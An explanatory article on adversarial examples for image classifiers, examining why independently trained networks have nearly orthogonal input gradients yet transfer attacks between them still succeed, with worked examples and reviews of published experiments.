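# Why independently trained neural networks have different input gradients, and what this means for attacks on unseen models

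## Input gradients and attacks through a substitute network

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. In the standard case, a person sees no difference between a photograph and its altered copy, but an image classifier labels only the original correctly. Attackers usually find such a change using the network's input gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the network's error. Computing this gradient requires the network's weights, which an outsider does not have. But an outsider can train or download a substitute network for the same task, compute the change on the substitute, and try it on the hidden network. Researchers call this a transfer attack. It often succeeds, which is surprising because separately trained networks have input gradients that point in almost unrelated directions.

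### The loss as a function of the input

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, its pixel values), returns a probability for each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest probability. The probabilities depend on the weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how poorly the output fits the true label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the true label (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*). The loss is 0.11 if the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1.

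The input gradient, written $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that pixel changes and everything else, including the weights, is held fixed. Together, the entries give the direction in input space in which the loss rises fastest from $x$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training, also computes the input gradient in a single call.

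Readers who have met "loss surfaces" before have probably met a different one. Training holds the data fixed and moves the weights downhill. An attack holds the weights fixed and moves the input uphill. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both movements into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

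Here $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network on the resulting adversarial examples so that it resists them. This combined procedure is called adversarial training.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) distinguishes the "input loss landscape" from the "weight loss landscape", which show how the loss changes with the input and with the weights, respectively. A toy experiment in *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) compared three networks with the same structure but different numbers of weights. They were equally robust to changes in the input but differed greatly in their sensitivity to weight changes chosen to increase the loss. A picture of one landscape is therefore poor evidence about the other, and the input loss landscape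 is the one that matters for attacks.

### A worked case with four inputs

Take a classifier with four inputs and two labels, A and B. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results into a score, and outputs A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Let the weights be $w = (1, -2, 3, -1)$ and the input $x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2)$, with A as the true label. The score is $0.5 - 0.8 + 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.4$, so the classifier correctly outputs A. The logistic function, which converts scores to probabilities, gives A a probability of 0.60, and the loss is 0.51.

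The loss rises as the score falls, so the input gradient points in the opposite direction to the weights. It is $-0.40\,w$, or $(-0.40, 0.80, -1.20, 0.40)$. An attacker who may change each input by at most 0.1 raises the loss most by changing every input by the full 0.1, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.

| Input | Weight | Before | After | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
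| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The score drops by 0.7 to −0.3, the label changes to B, and the loss rises to 0.85. Moving each input by 0.1 with the signs (+, +, −, −) instead lowers the score by only 0.3, so the label stays A.

A change of 0.1 is not especially small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the example has only four inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that the same change per value shifts the score more when there are more inputs. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, a change of $\epsilon$ per value shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The paper reports that applying the step to a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, on images of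 784 pixels, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel changed by a quarter of the brightness range.

### One step and many steps

To attack a real network, the attacker first has to choose a perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed, and a norm to measure it. The maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value, as in the example above. The L2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Both are used to approximate whether a person would notice the change, and they can be poor approximations outside images. For example, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first released in 2013) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content to a file but cannot feasibly remove any.

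Close to $x$, the loss is roughly a linear function of the change: $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot g$, where $g$ is the input gradient. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the change that makes this approximation as large as possible for each budget $\epsilon$:

$$\text{L2: } \; \delta = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \qquad\qquad \text{maximum norm: } \; \delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

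The maximum-norm version is the "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues. In the four-input case, its step has a Euclidean length of 0.2 and lowers the score by 0.70. An L2 step of the same length lowers the score by 0.77. It changes the inputs by about $(-0.05, +0.10, -0.15, +0.05)$, with the largest change on the heavily weighted third input.

On a linear classifier nothing beats these steps, since the gradient of the score is the same everywhere. A network's gradient turns as the input moves. How little it turns between nearby inputs is the network's smoothness, and where smoothness is low, one long step soon heads the wrong way. The remedy is to take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each, an attack that Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method":

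$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the budget if a step leaves it. For the maximum norm, $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For L2, the attacker steps along $g/\|g\|_2$ and shrinks the total change to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. Mądry and colleagues call this method projected gradient descent.

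They also ran this attack on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, starting from 100,000 random points around single images. The final losses were nearly the same every time, but the angles between pairs of end points were close to 90 degrees. So even a single network has a great many harmful changes that barely resemble one another.

The attacks so far are untargeted. They raise the loss on the true label $y$, and any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack tries to make the model predict a wrong label $y^*$ that the attacker chose in advance. It uses the same formulas but replaces $y$ with $y^*$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss on $y^*$.

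### Attacks on a network the attacker cannot see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim network's weights and computes the adversarial example on that network. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the example on a surrogate, a network whose weights the attacker has, and the example is meant to fool a different network, the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) sets a strict condition that the attacker has no access to the target's weights or gradients and sends it no queries while making the example.

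That last condition separates transfer attacks from query attacks, in which the attacker submits inputs to the target and adjusts them according to the replies. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) divides query attacks into score-based attacks, which use the target's output probabilities, and decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. In both, a query budget limits the attacker. With enough replies, the attacker can estimate the target's gradient and hardly needs other networks to have similar gradients, whereas a transfer attack depends heavily on that similarity.

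Some well-known attacks both query the target and use a surrogate network. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent synthetic inputs to an online classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, trained a surrogate on the labels it returned, and computed adversarial examples on the surrogate. The target misclassified 84% of these examples. The researchers also observed that their surrogates' gradients were correlated with the target's. This is less surprising than it would be for independently trained networks, because the surrogates had learned from the target's labels.

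The literature uses "black-box attacks" for all of these attacks, even though they assume different levels of attacker knowledge. Demontis and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can collect data from the same distribution as the target's training set. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies that assumption as "gray-box" and reserves "black-box" for attackers with minimal or no knowledge. By NIST's definition, most transfer experiments are gray-box because the surrogate and target share a training set.

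The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on a surrogate that also fool the target. Papers differ on which examples they count. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide the number of examples that the target misclassifies by the number made, including those that failed on the surrogate. Images that the target would have misclassified without the attack raise such a rate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, avoided this problem by using only images that all their networks classified correctly. For targeted attacks, they counted an example as transferring only if the target output the attacker's chosen label.

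A result in Wang and colleagues' benchmark counts against thinking of the surrogate as a rough copy of the target. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 itself on 49.2% of images and VGG-16, a network of a different design, on 54.6%. The iterated attack, which follows the surrogate's gradient more closely, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%.

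### The angle between two gradients

To compare two networks at the same input, researchers take the cosine of the angle between their input gradients $g$ and $h$:

$$\cos(g,h) = \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|_2 \, \|h\|_2}$$

This gradient cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, which cancel.

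Let the four-input classifier now be the surrogate, and add a target with weights $v = (2, 1, 1, 2)$ and a constant of −1.7 in its score. On the same input the target's score is also 0.4, so it outputs A too. The two input gradients are $-0.40\,w$ and $-0.40\,v$, and their cosine is that of the weight vectors:

$$\frac{(1)(2) + (-2)(1) + (3)(1) + (-1)(2)}{\sqrt{15}\,\sqrt{10}} = \frac{1}{12.25} \approx 0.08$$

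The angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is about 85 degrees. The sign step that flipped the surrogate's label changes the target's score by $-0.2 + 0.1 - 0.1 + 0.2 = 0$. The surrogate's L2 step of length 0.2 lowers the target's score by 0.05, but a step of the same length along the target's own gradient would lower it by 0.63 and flip the label. The surrogate's step achieves 8% of the largest reduction possible for its length, which matches the cosine of the angle between the gradients.

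### Transfer in the first papers

Attacks do transfer between networks, although by this reasoning a surrogate with a nearly perpendicular gradient should be useless. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", already reported transfer. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two separate halves, and trained two small networks on one half and a third on the other. For each network, they searched for the smallest change to each test image that made the network misclassify it. Changes made for one of the first two networks raised the third's error only to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes by roughly two thirds, the third network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the enlarged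 size. The enlarged changes caused 98% error on the other network trained on the first half, which had different layer sizes.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that random noise has, on average, a dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so its effect is a baseline for changes unrelated to the target's gradient. The transferred changes had about sixteen times the effect of noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested networks that differed only in their seed, the random number that fixes a training run's initial weights and, usually, the order of its data. They trained twelve digit classifiers from different seeds and averaged their outputs. The averaged output had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial examples made against all twelve classifiers together, and 87.9% on examples made against just one of them.

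Their explanation was that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. A harmful direction then needs only a positive dot product with the target's gradient and a large enough $\epsilon$, and the similarity between networks would make the dot product positive. Some support came from a comparison of a deep network with a simple linear one. When both misclassified an example made using the deep network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

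Liu and colleagues compared five large networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and found that the input gradients of different networks were close to orthogonal. If the account above were complete, these gradients would be well aligned. They also made adversarial examples on each network by taking a single, fairly large step along its gradient, and tested them on the other four. The transfer rate was at least 75% for all twenty pairings.

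## How far the gradients of different networks disagree

Liu and colleagues based their report of near-orthogonal gradients on a small experiment. They downloaded five ImageNet classifiers trained by other groups: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which share one design at three depths, and VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which have two other designs. They randomly selected 100 ImageNet validation images that all five networks classified correctly. They computed the gradient cosine for each pair of networks on each image, then averaged each pair's cosines over the images.

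| | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.04 | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A cosine of 0.04 corresponds to an angle of 87.7 degrees, and 0.01 to 89.4 degrees. Gradients are most closely aligned between pairs of ResNets and least aligned between GoogLeNet and the ResNets, but the largest and smallest angles differ by less than two degrees.

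Liu and colleagues attack with the loss $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true label, instead of the cross-entropy $-\log p$. The gradient of either loss is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by a negative number, so both point the same way and the choice of loss doesn't change the cosines.

The averaging could matter more, because an average of 0.02 might mean either that nearly every image has a cosine of about 0.02 or that large positive and negative cosines cancel. Liu and colleagues write that the gradients are orthogonal for most images, which suggests the first, but their table doesn't show how much the cosines vary between images.

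### The level expected by chance

Two unrelated vectors also have a cosine near zero, and it is typically closer to zero when the number of dimensions, $d$, is larger. We can choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. If the second vector has length 1 and a random direction, the cosine is its first coordinate. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each square is $1/d$ on average. The first coordinate is negative as often as positive, so its mean is zero and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

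For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, $d$ is 150,528 and the standard deviation is 0.0026. The cosine of 0.04 between ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 is then about 15 standard deviations above zero, and even 0.01 is almost four above. (With four inputs the standard deviation is 0.5, so the cosine of 0.08 in the worked case could easily be chance.) These figures are for a single image. Averaging over 100 independent images makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, which makes chance look even less likely.

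But this calculation treats the 150,528 entries of a gradient as if each varied independently, and they don't. An image network applies the same overlapping filters to neighbouring pixels, so their gradient entries tend to be related. Suppose the gradients of both networks vary around zero, with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along a common set of perpendicular axes. The standard deviation of the cosine is then roughly

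$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If all the variances are equal, the effective number of dimensions $d_{\text{eff}}$ is $d$. If a few axes have most of the variance, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is far smaller than $d$, and unrelated gradients will often have cosines far enough from zero to be unlikely under the simple baseline.

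Correlation between pixels widens the spread of chance cosines but leaves it centred on zero. As an exaggerated example, suppose the gradient is constant over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and the same in all three colours. It then has only 784 independent values, and chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.036, so a cosine of 0.04 on one image would be nothing special. The average over 100 images would have a standard deviation of only 0.0036. The ResNet averages in the table would then be eight to eleven standard deviations above zero. GoogLeNet's average of 0.01 with each ResNet would be fewer than three above zero, and possibly fewer than two, because Liu and colleagues round to two decimals.

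The centre moves if both networks share a direction that raises the loss on almost any image. Such directions seem to exist. Liu and colleagues cite concurrent work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found single perturbations that fool a network on many images and also fool other networks.

A better baseline would compare one network's gradient at one image with the other network's gradient at a different image. With 100 images, each pair of networks has 9,900 such combinations. These mismatched pairs contain the same correlations between pixels and the same common directions as the matched pairs, so any excess in the matched average comes from agreement about the particular image. Mismatching only within a category would also show how much of that excess comes from the shared label. Liu and colleagues don't report such a baseline. Subtracting it would be a mistake for an attacker,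 though, because a harmful direction that works on every image is at least as useful as one that works on a single image.

Comparisons of networks' internal representations, the values that their hidden layers compute, have a similar problem. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, showed that correlations between features within a single example make networks look considerably more alike than they are. To correct for this, they constructed images that contain only the features a given network uses, and found much lower similarity between architectures than earlier studies had found.

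The number of pixels also complicates comparisons between datasets. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measured an average cosine of 0.141 between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. That is seven times the 0.02 between VGG-16 and the ResNets on ImageNet. But a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the simple baseline has a standard deviation of 0.018. Each cosine is about 7.8 times the baseline's standard deviation for its own dataset. The match is partly luck, because the 0.02 is rounded, and a component the gradients really share wouldn't have to shrink as images grow. Still, the raw cosines aren't enough to conclude that networks for small images agree seven times as well.

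### Different seeds

The five ImageNet networks differ in architecture, initial weights, data order and training details, and have little in common except the training set. We therefore can't tell from the cosines between their gradients which of these differences matters.

The simplest comparison keeps everything the same except the seed. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, examined the input gradients of a classifier's logits, the scores that it computes for the labels before converting them to probabilities. They found that these gradients fluctuate considerably with the randomness of training, including the random initial weights. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients,

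$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, \nabla_x z_k$$

where $z_k$ and $p_k$ are the logit and the probability of label $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. So the fluctuations should generally carry over to the gradient that an attacker uses.

That work tested saliency maps, which people use to explain a network's decisions by marking the pixels that matter most to its output. Several popular methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, differed in how noisy their maps were, but with each method two training runs could still produce qualitatively different explanations. Woerl and colleagues also found that averaging over networks removes noisy artefacts. When they combined the gradients of 20 networks to generate images of what the networks respond to, the features appeared more complete than with one network.

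A little arithmetic shows why averaging can help even where single networks barely agree. Suppose that every pair of networks in a large collection has the same cosine $\rho$. Scale their gradients to length 1, average those of $k$ networks, and do the same for $k$ others. The cosine between the two averages is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.02$ and $k = 20$, this is 0.29. The gradients of two networks can therefore have a cosine of only 0.02 and still share a component that is far from negligible, even though each network's own deviations almost completely hide it.

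In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured the cosines between the input gradients of different seeds, although for an unusual task, estimating optic flow (how each part of a scene moves). Fifty of the networks are trained versions of flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of the real one. The other six are ordinary convolutional networks (CNNs), two seeds at each of three sizes. Dhawan computed the input gradients of all 56 on films of moving stripes, at two contrasts and in two directions of motion, and averaged the cosines over these four conditions.

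| Networks compared | Pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Two flyvis models | 1,225 | 0.137 |
| Two CNNs of the same size, different seeds | 3 | −0.076 |
| Two CNNs of different sizes | 12 | 0.027 |
| A flyvis model and a CNN | 300 | −0.005 |

The −0.076 is the cleanest comparison of seeds in the table, but it comes from only three pairs of networks, so it is weak evidence that CNNs from different seeds tend to have opposed gradients. The stripes make it weaker, because a gradient on a striped film probably repeats with the stripes. That leaves few effective dimensions, and two otherwise similar repeating patterns can have a negative cosine if they are shifted relative to each other.

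The flyvis figure is based on much more data. Dhawan notes that it is consistent with the models sharing an architecture and training objective. But two CNNs of the same size also share both, and they show no such agreement. The fly's wiring may leave less room for training runs to diverge, because a flyvis model has only 734 adjustable values outside the part that reads out the flow.

The average cosine poorly predicted how often attacks transferred. The attacks were designed to reverse the direction of motion that a network outputs. At a fixed perturbation budget, they transferred between same-size CNNs in half of the 24 trials, despite the negative average cosine, and between flyvis models in 61% of trials. When each attack was only as large as needed to succeed on its surrogate, transfer was more common between the CNNs (29%) than between the flyvis models (15%).

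The seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dhawan separates their effects. The cosine between gradients of networks trained with different seeds therefore measures the joint effect. Separating the two would take one set of networks that differ only in initial weights and another that differ only in data order.

### Architecture

Liu and colleagues' table suggests that networks of similar design agree more. The three ResNet pairs have cosines of 0.03 to 0.04, and the seven other pairs have cosines of 0.01 to 0.02. But the ResNets may also share more of their training procedure, since one group released all three. Dhawan's CNNs show the opposite pattern, with more agreement between sizes than within a size, but three pairs are too few to be strong evidence.

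A larger comparison exists for transfer, though not for gradients. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) covers 69 architectures and rates two networks as similar if attacks on one tend to fool the other. Changing the architecture altered this similarity more than changing the initial weights or training settings such as the learning rate. The paper concludes that designing a new architecture adds more diversity to a set of networks than retraining an old one. If transfer depends on gradient similarity, architecture should also affect gradients more than initial weights do. But this is an inference from transfer, and Dhawan's results show that transfer and gradient similarity do not always correspond.

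Zhang and colleagues compared gradients between networks of the same architecture trained from different seeds, and used the results to predict what would happen between different architectures. They justified this with the triangle inequality: the angle between gradients A and C is at most the angle between A and B plus the angle between B and C. This barely constrains the angle when the other two are large. A cosine of 0.141 is an angle of about 82 degrees, so two gradients that both have this cosine with a third could be up to 164 degrees apart. Zhang and colleagues also measured pairs of different architectures directly, and the training methods had broadly similar effects there, which does support the prediction.

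### Training data and training method

Those direct measurements are also the best evidence on the training data. The surrogate was always a ResNet-18 and the target a VGG-16, both for CIFAR-10. Besides standard training, Zhang and colleagues used four common ways of altering the data:

- Cutout blanks out a random part of each image.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels.
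- Mixup blends two whole images and their labels.
- Label smoothing leaves the image alone and moves some of the probability from the true label to the others.

| Training of the surrogate | Cosine with a standard target | Cosine with a target trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 0.140 |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 0.160 |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 0.022 |

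Every alteration lowers the cosine with a standard target, and the three that change the labels lower it most. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that a shift in the training data reduces gradient similarity. The Mixup results fit the hypothesis well, because a surrogate trained with Mixup has a low cosine with a standard target but a higher cosine with a Mixup target than two standard networks have with each other.

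Mismatched training data can't fully explain the disagreement. Two networks trained with label smoothing learn from data altered in the same way, yet their input gradients have a cosine similarity of only 0.022, about one standard deviation on the simple chance baseline for a single image. CutMix pairs also agree poorly. Some training methods therefore produce networks whose gradients differ from those of every other network, including networks trained the same way.

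On ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix again greatly reduced similarity, while Cutout barely changed it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Cutout's effect differed from that on CIFAR-10 because the networks had different starting points. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks from scratch but started the ImageNette networks from pretrained ImageNet classifiers, which had already seen the complete images. The ImageNette results are also less informative about independent training, because networks that start from the same pretrained classifier share much of their training history.

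Changing the training method can also raise the cosine, even with the same data. Sharpness-aware minimization searches for weights around which the training loss stays low. A surrogate trained this way had a cosine of 0.196 with the standard target, and it also had a higher cosine than the standard surrogate with the targets trained with each of the alterations above. Adding a penalty on how strongly the network's outputs change with the input raised the cosine with the standard target to 0.219, which is still an angle of 77 degrees.

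All of these experiments alter a dataset. None of them tests two networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data, which is the more likely situation for an outsider who collects images independently. Szegedy and colleagues did train networks on separate halves of MNIST, but they measured transfer and did not compare gradients.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks, which have learned to resist attacks, are the main exception to the general disagreement. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the input gradients of an adversarially trained surrogate had a cosine similarity of 0.178 with those of an adversarially trained target, compared with 0.131 for a standard surrogate and the same target. With a standard target, the adversarially trained surrogate's similarity was 0.139, practically the same as the standard surrogate's. This surrogate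 had trained against very small perturbations, and when they used larger ones, similarity to standard targets fell steadily on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette.

The gradients of adversarially trained networks were also unusually similar to those of networks trained with a penalty on the size of the input gradient or on the sensitivity of the outputs. These penalties don't use adversarial examples, but like adversarial training, they directly limit how sharply a network reacts to small changes in its input.

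Studies of internal representations have found the same tendency. Jones and colleagues, whose correction for correlated features had lowered the similarity between architectures, found that it rises again as the networks become more robust. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) studied invariances, which are changes to the input that leave a network's representation unchanged. It compared two ResNets and two VGG networks on CIFAR-10, each trained from two seeds. With standard training, the ResNets shared many invariances with each other. With adversarial training, the overlap was similarly high across all four architectures. It was lower between a standard network and an adversarially trained one, even when both were ResNets.

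If a small change to the input in some direction leaves a network's last hidden layer unchanged, it also leaves the loss unchanged, so the input gradient has no component in that direction. Two networks that share many of these invariances must both have their gradients in the smaller space of remaining directions. This makes larger cosines between the gradients possible, but they can still point in different directions within that space.

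Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, doubt that a cosine over the whole image is the right measure for adversarially trained classifiers. The gradients of these classifiers are close to zero over much of the image, and the few areas that remain sensitive tend to lie on objects. They argue that a whole-image cosine treats every pixel as an active contributor, including those the network practically ignores. They instead replace each entry of the gradient with 0 if its size is below a threshold, and otherwise with +1 or −1 according to its sign, then take the cosine of the resulting maps.

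One study compared the gradient maps of four standard ImageNet classifiers and four adversarially trained ones on 100 images that every network classified correctly. Each group contained a ResNet-50 and three more recent designs. The similarity between maps was near zero for any two standard classifiers, and for a standard classifier paired with an adversarially trained one. It was positive for every pair of adversarially trained classifiers, despite their different architectures.

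The objection is only partly right. An ordinary cosine multiplies the two gradients entry by entry, so a pixel with a tiny entry already counts for very little. The new measure has a larger effect on the remaining pixels, which it weights equally. Equal weighting suits attacks with a maximum-norm budget, because they use only the signs of the gradient. In the four-input example, the signs of the two gradients agree on two inputs and disagree on the other two, so the cosine of the signs is 0, which matches the fact that the sign step doesn't affect the target.

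Another drawback is that the threshold is the same for all networks, while the length of a gradient depends on how confident the network is. In the worked case, the gradient was 0.40 times the weights because the classifier gave the true label a probability of 0.60. At a probability of 0.9999, the factor would be 0.0001, and most entries might drop below the threshold. Comparisons between standard and adversarially trained classifiers therefore mix direction with confidence, which an ordinary cosine avoids. This probably doesn't explain the main result, since the standard classifiers' maps were noisy rather than empty.

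Wang, Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into input for a language model. They compared CLIP, a widely used encoder, with three adversarially trained encoders of the same architecture, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. The maps of these three resembled one another and had almost nothing in common with CLIP's. The three are not independent, because their developers made each of them by retraining CLIP, but inherited weights can hardly explain why their maps resemble one another and not CLIP's.

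## Why separate training runs end with different gradients

Two networks trained on the same images, differing only in their random seed, reach about the same accuracy, but their input gradients can point in very different directions. A low training loss therefore doesn't fully determine the gradient, which also depends on the random choices in each run.

### Directions that the data never use

In MNIST images the corner pixels are always black, which a network typically receives as 0. Training changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the value of its pixel, so the weights on a corner pixel keep their random initial values. If an attacker brightens the corner, the output changes by an amount that depends on those values.

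Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work out the same effect for whole directions instead of single pixels. Their network has $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $m$ neurons:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x)$$

The sign of $N(x)$ is the predicted label, +1 or −1. Each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The entries of the first-layer weights $w_i$ start as independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$. Each $u_i$ is set randomly to $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and does not change during training. All the images lie in a linear subspace of dimension $d-\ell$, so every image has a component of zero along $\ell$ perpendicular directions.

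For an image $x$ with label $y$, the gradient that training uses to update $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \Big[\,L'\big(yN(x)\big)\; y\; u_i\; \mathbf{1}(w_i\cdot x > 0)\Big]\; x$$

Everything in the brackets is a single number, so the update is a multiple of $x$ and lies inside the subspace. The component of $w_i$ outside the subspace, $\hat w_i$, is therefore never updated and keeps its initial value throughout training.

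The input gradient of $N$ at an image $x_0$ is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the active neurons, those with a positive weighted sum. The part of the gradient outside the subspace is the same sum with $\hat w_i$ in place of $w_i$. The $\hat w_i$ don't affect which neurons are active, because $x_0$ has no component in their directions, and they didn't affect training, so they are still independent Gaussian vectors. With $k$ active neurons, this sum typically has length $\sqrt{k\ell/(md)}$. Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$ with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. If half the neurons are active and half the directions are unused, the typical length is 0.5 and the lower bound is 0.35.

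That is large enough to matter for attacks. An image with pixel values of order 1 has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. Training with the logistic loss hardly increases the size of the output once the label is safely correct, so for some images the output grows no faster than a power of $\log d$. A gradient of constant length then suggests that a change far shorter than the image can flip the label. Melamed and colleagues also prove that moving along one direction outside the subspace, forwards or backwards depending on the label, can flip the label of any image in the subspace. Unlike the bound on the gradient, this second proof requires many more unused directions than hidden neurons. For images with 3,072 values, the size of those in CIFAR-10, it covers only networks with at most eight hidden neurons.

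Melamed and colleagues analyse one network at a time, so extending their result to two seeds is an inference, though a small one. The part of the gradient outside the subspace is a Gaussian vector with no preferred direction, and a second seed gives an independent vector. The cosine between these two parts is therefore zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. (Using the gradient of the loss instead of the output doesn't change the cosine, because the label is the same and both gradients are multiplied by numbers of the same sign.) The parts inside the subspace depend on the data and may well agree. If they have a cosine of $c$ and make up a share $q$ of each gradient's squared length, the cosine of the whole gradients is about $qc$ on average. With $q = 0.1$ and $c = 0.4$ it is 0.04, as low as the cosines between ImageNet networks. Two networks' gradients could therefore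 agree substantially within the subspace and still be almost at right angles overall.

Real images only roughly satisfy the assumption. Melamed and colleagues report that 95% of the variance lies in 216 of 3,072 perpendicular directions for CIFAR-10 and 153 of 784 for MNIST. The other directions contain the remaining 5%, so the weights in most of them receive small updates instead of none. Convolutional networks fit the argument less well. A first-layer filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and training applies it to patches at every position in every image. These patches probably vary at least a little in all 27 directions. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks and data on curved surfaces as open questions.

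They did test slightly deeper networks. In one experiment they reduced MNIST images to 32 dimensions, trained three-layer networks from first-layer weights of different sizes, and attacked 200 images. When the initial weights were smaller, attacks outside the subspace had to change the image more, while attacks inside it needed about the same change as with larger weights. So the initial weights still affected the gradient in these networks after training.

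### Whether training erases the initial randomness

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) seems to contradict this. It compared networks' input gradients, pixel by pixel, before and after standard training on four image datasets. The values were uncorrelated, and the trained gradients were at least ten times larger. The paper concluded that random initialization has little role in determining the gradients after training.

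Taken literally, Melamed and colleagues' theorem implies that the outside parts of the gradient before and after training are visibly correlated. Both are sums of the same frozen vectors, but over different sets of active neurons. If half the neurons are active each time and the two sets are unrelated, the sums share half their terms and have a cosine of about 0.5. Shah and colleagues' networks clearly don't show this correlation.

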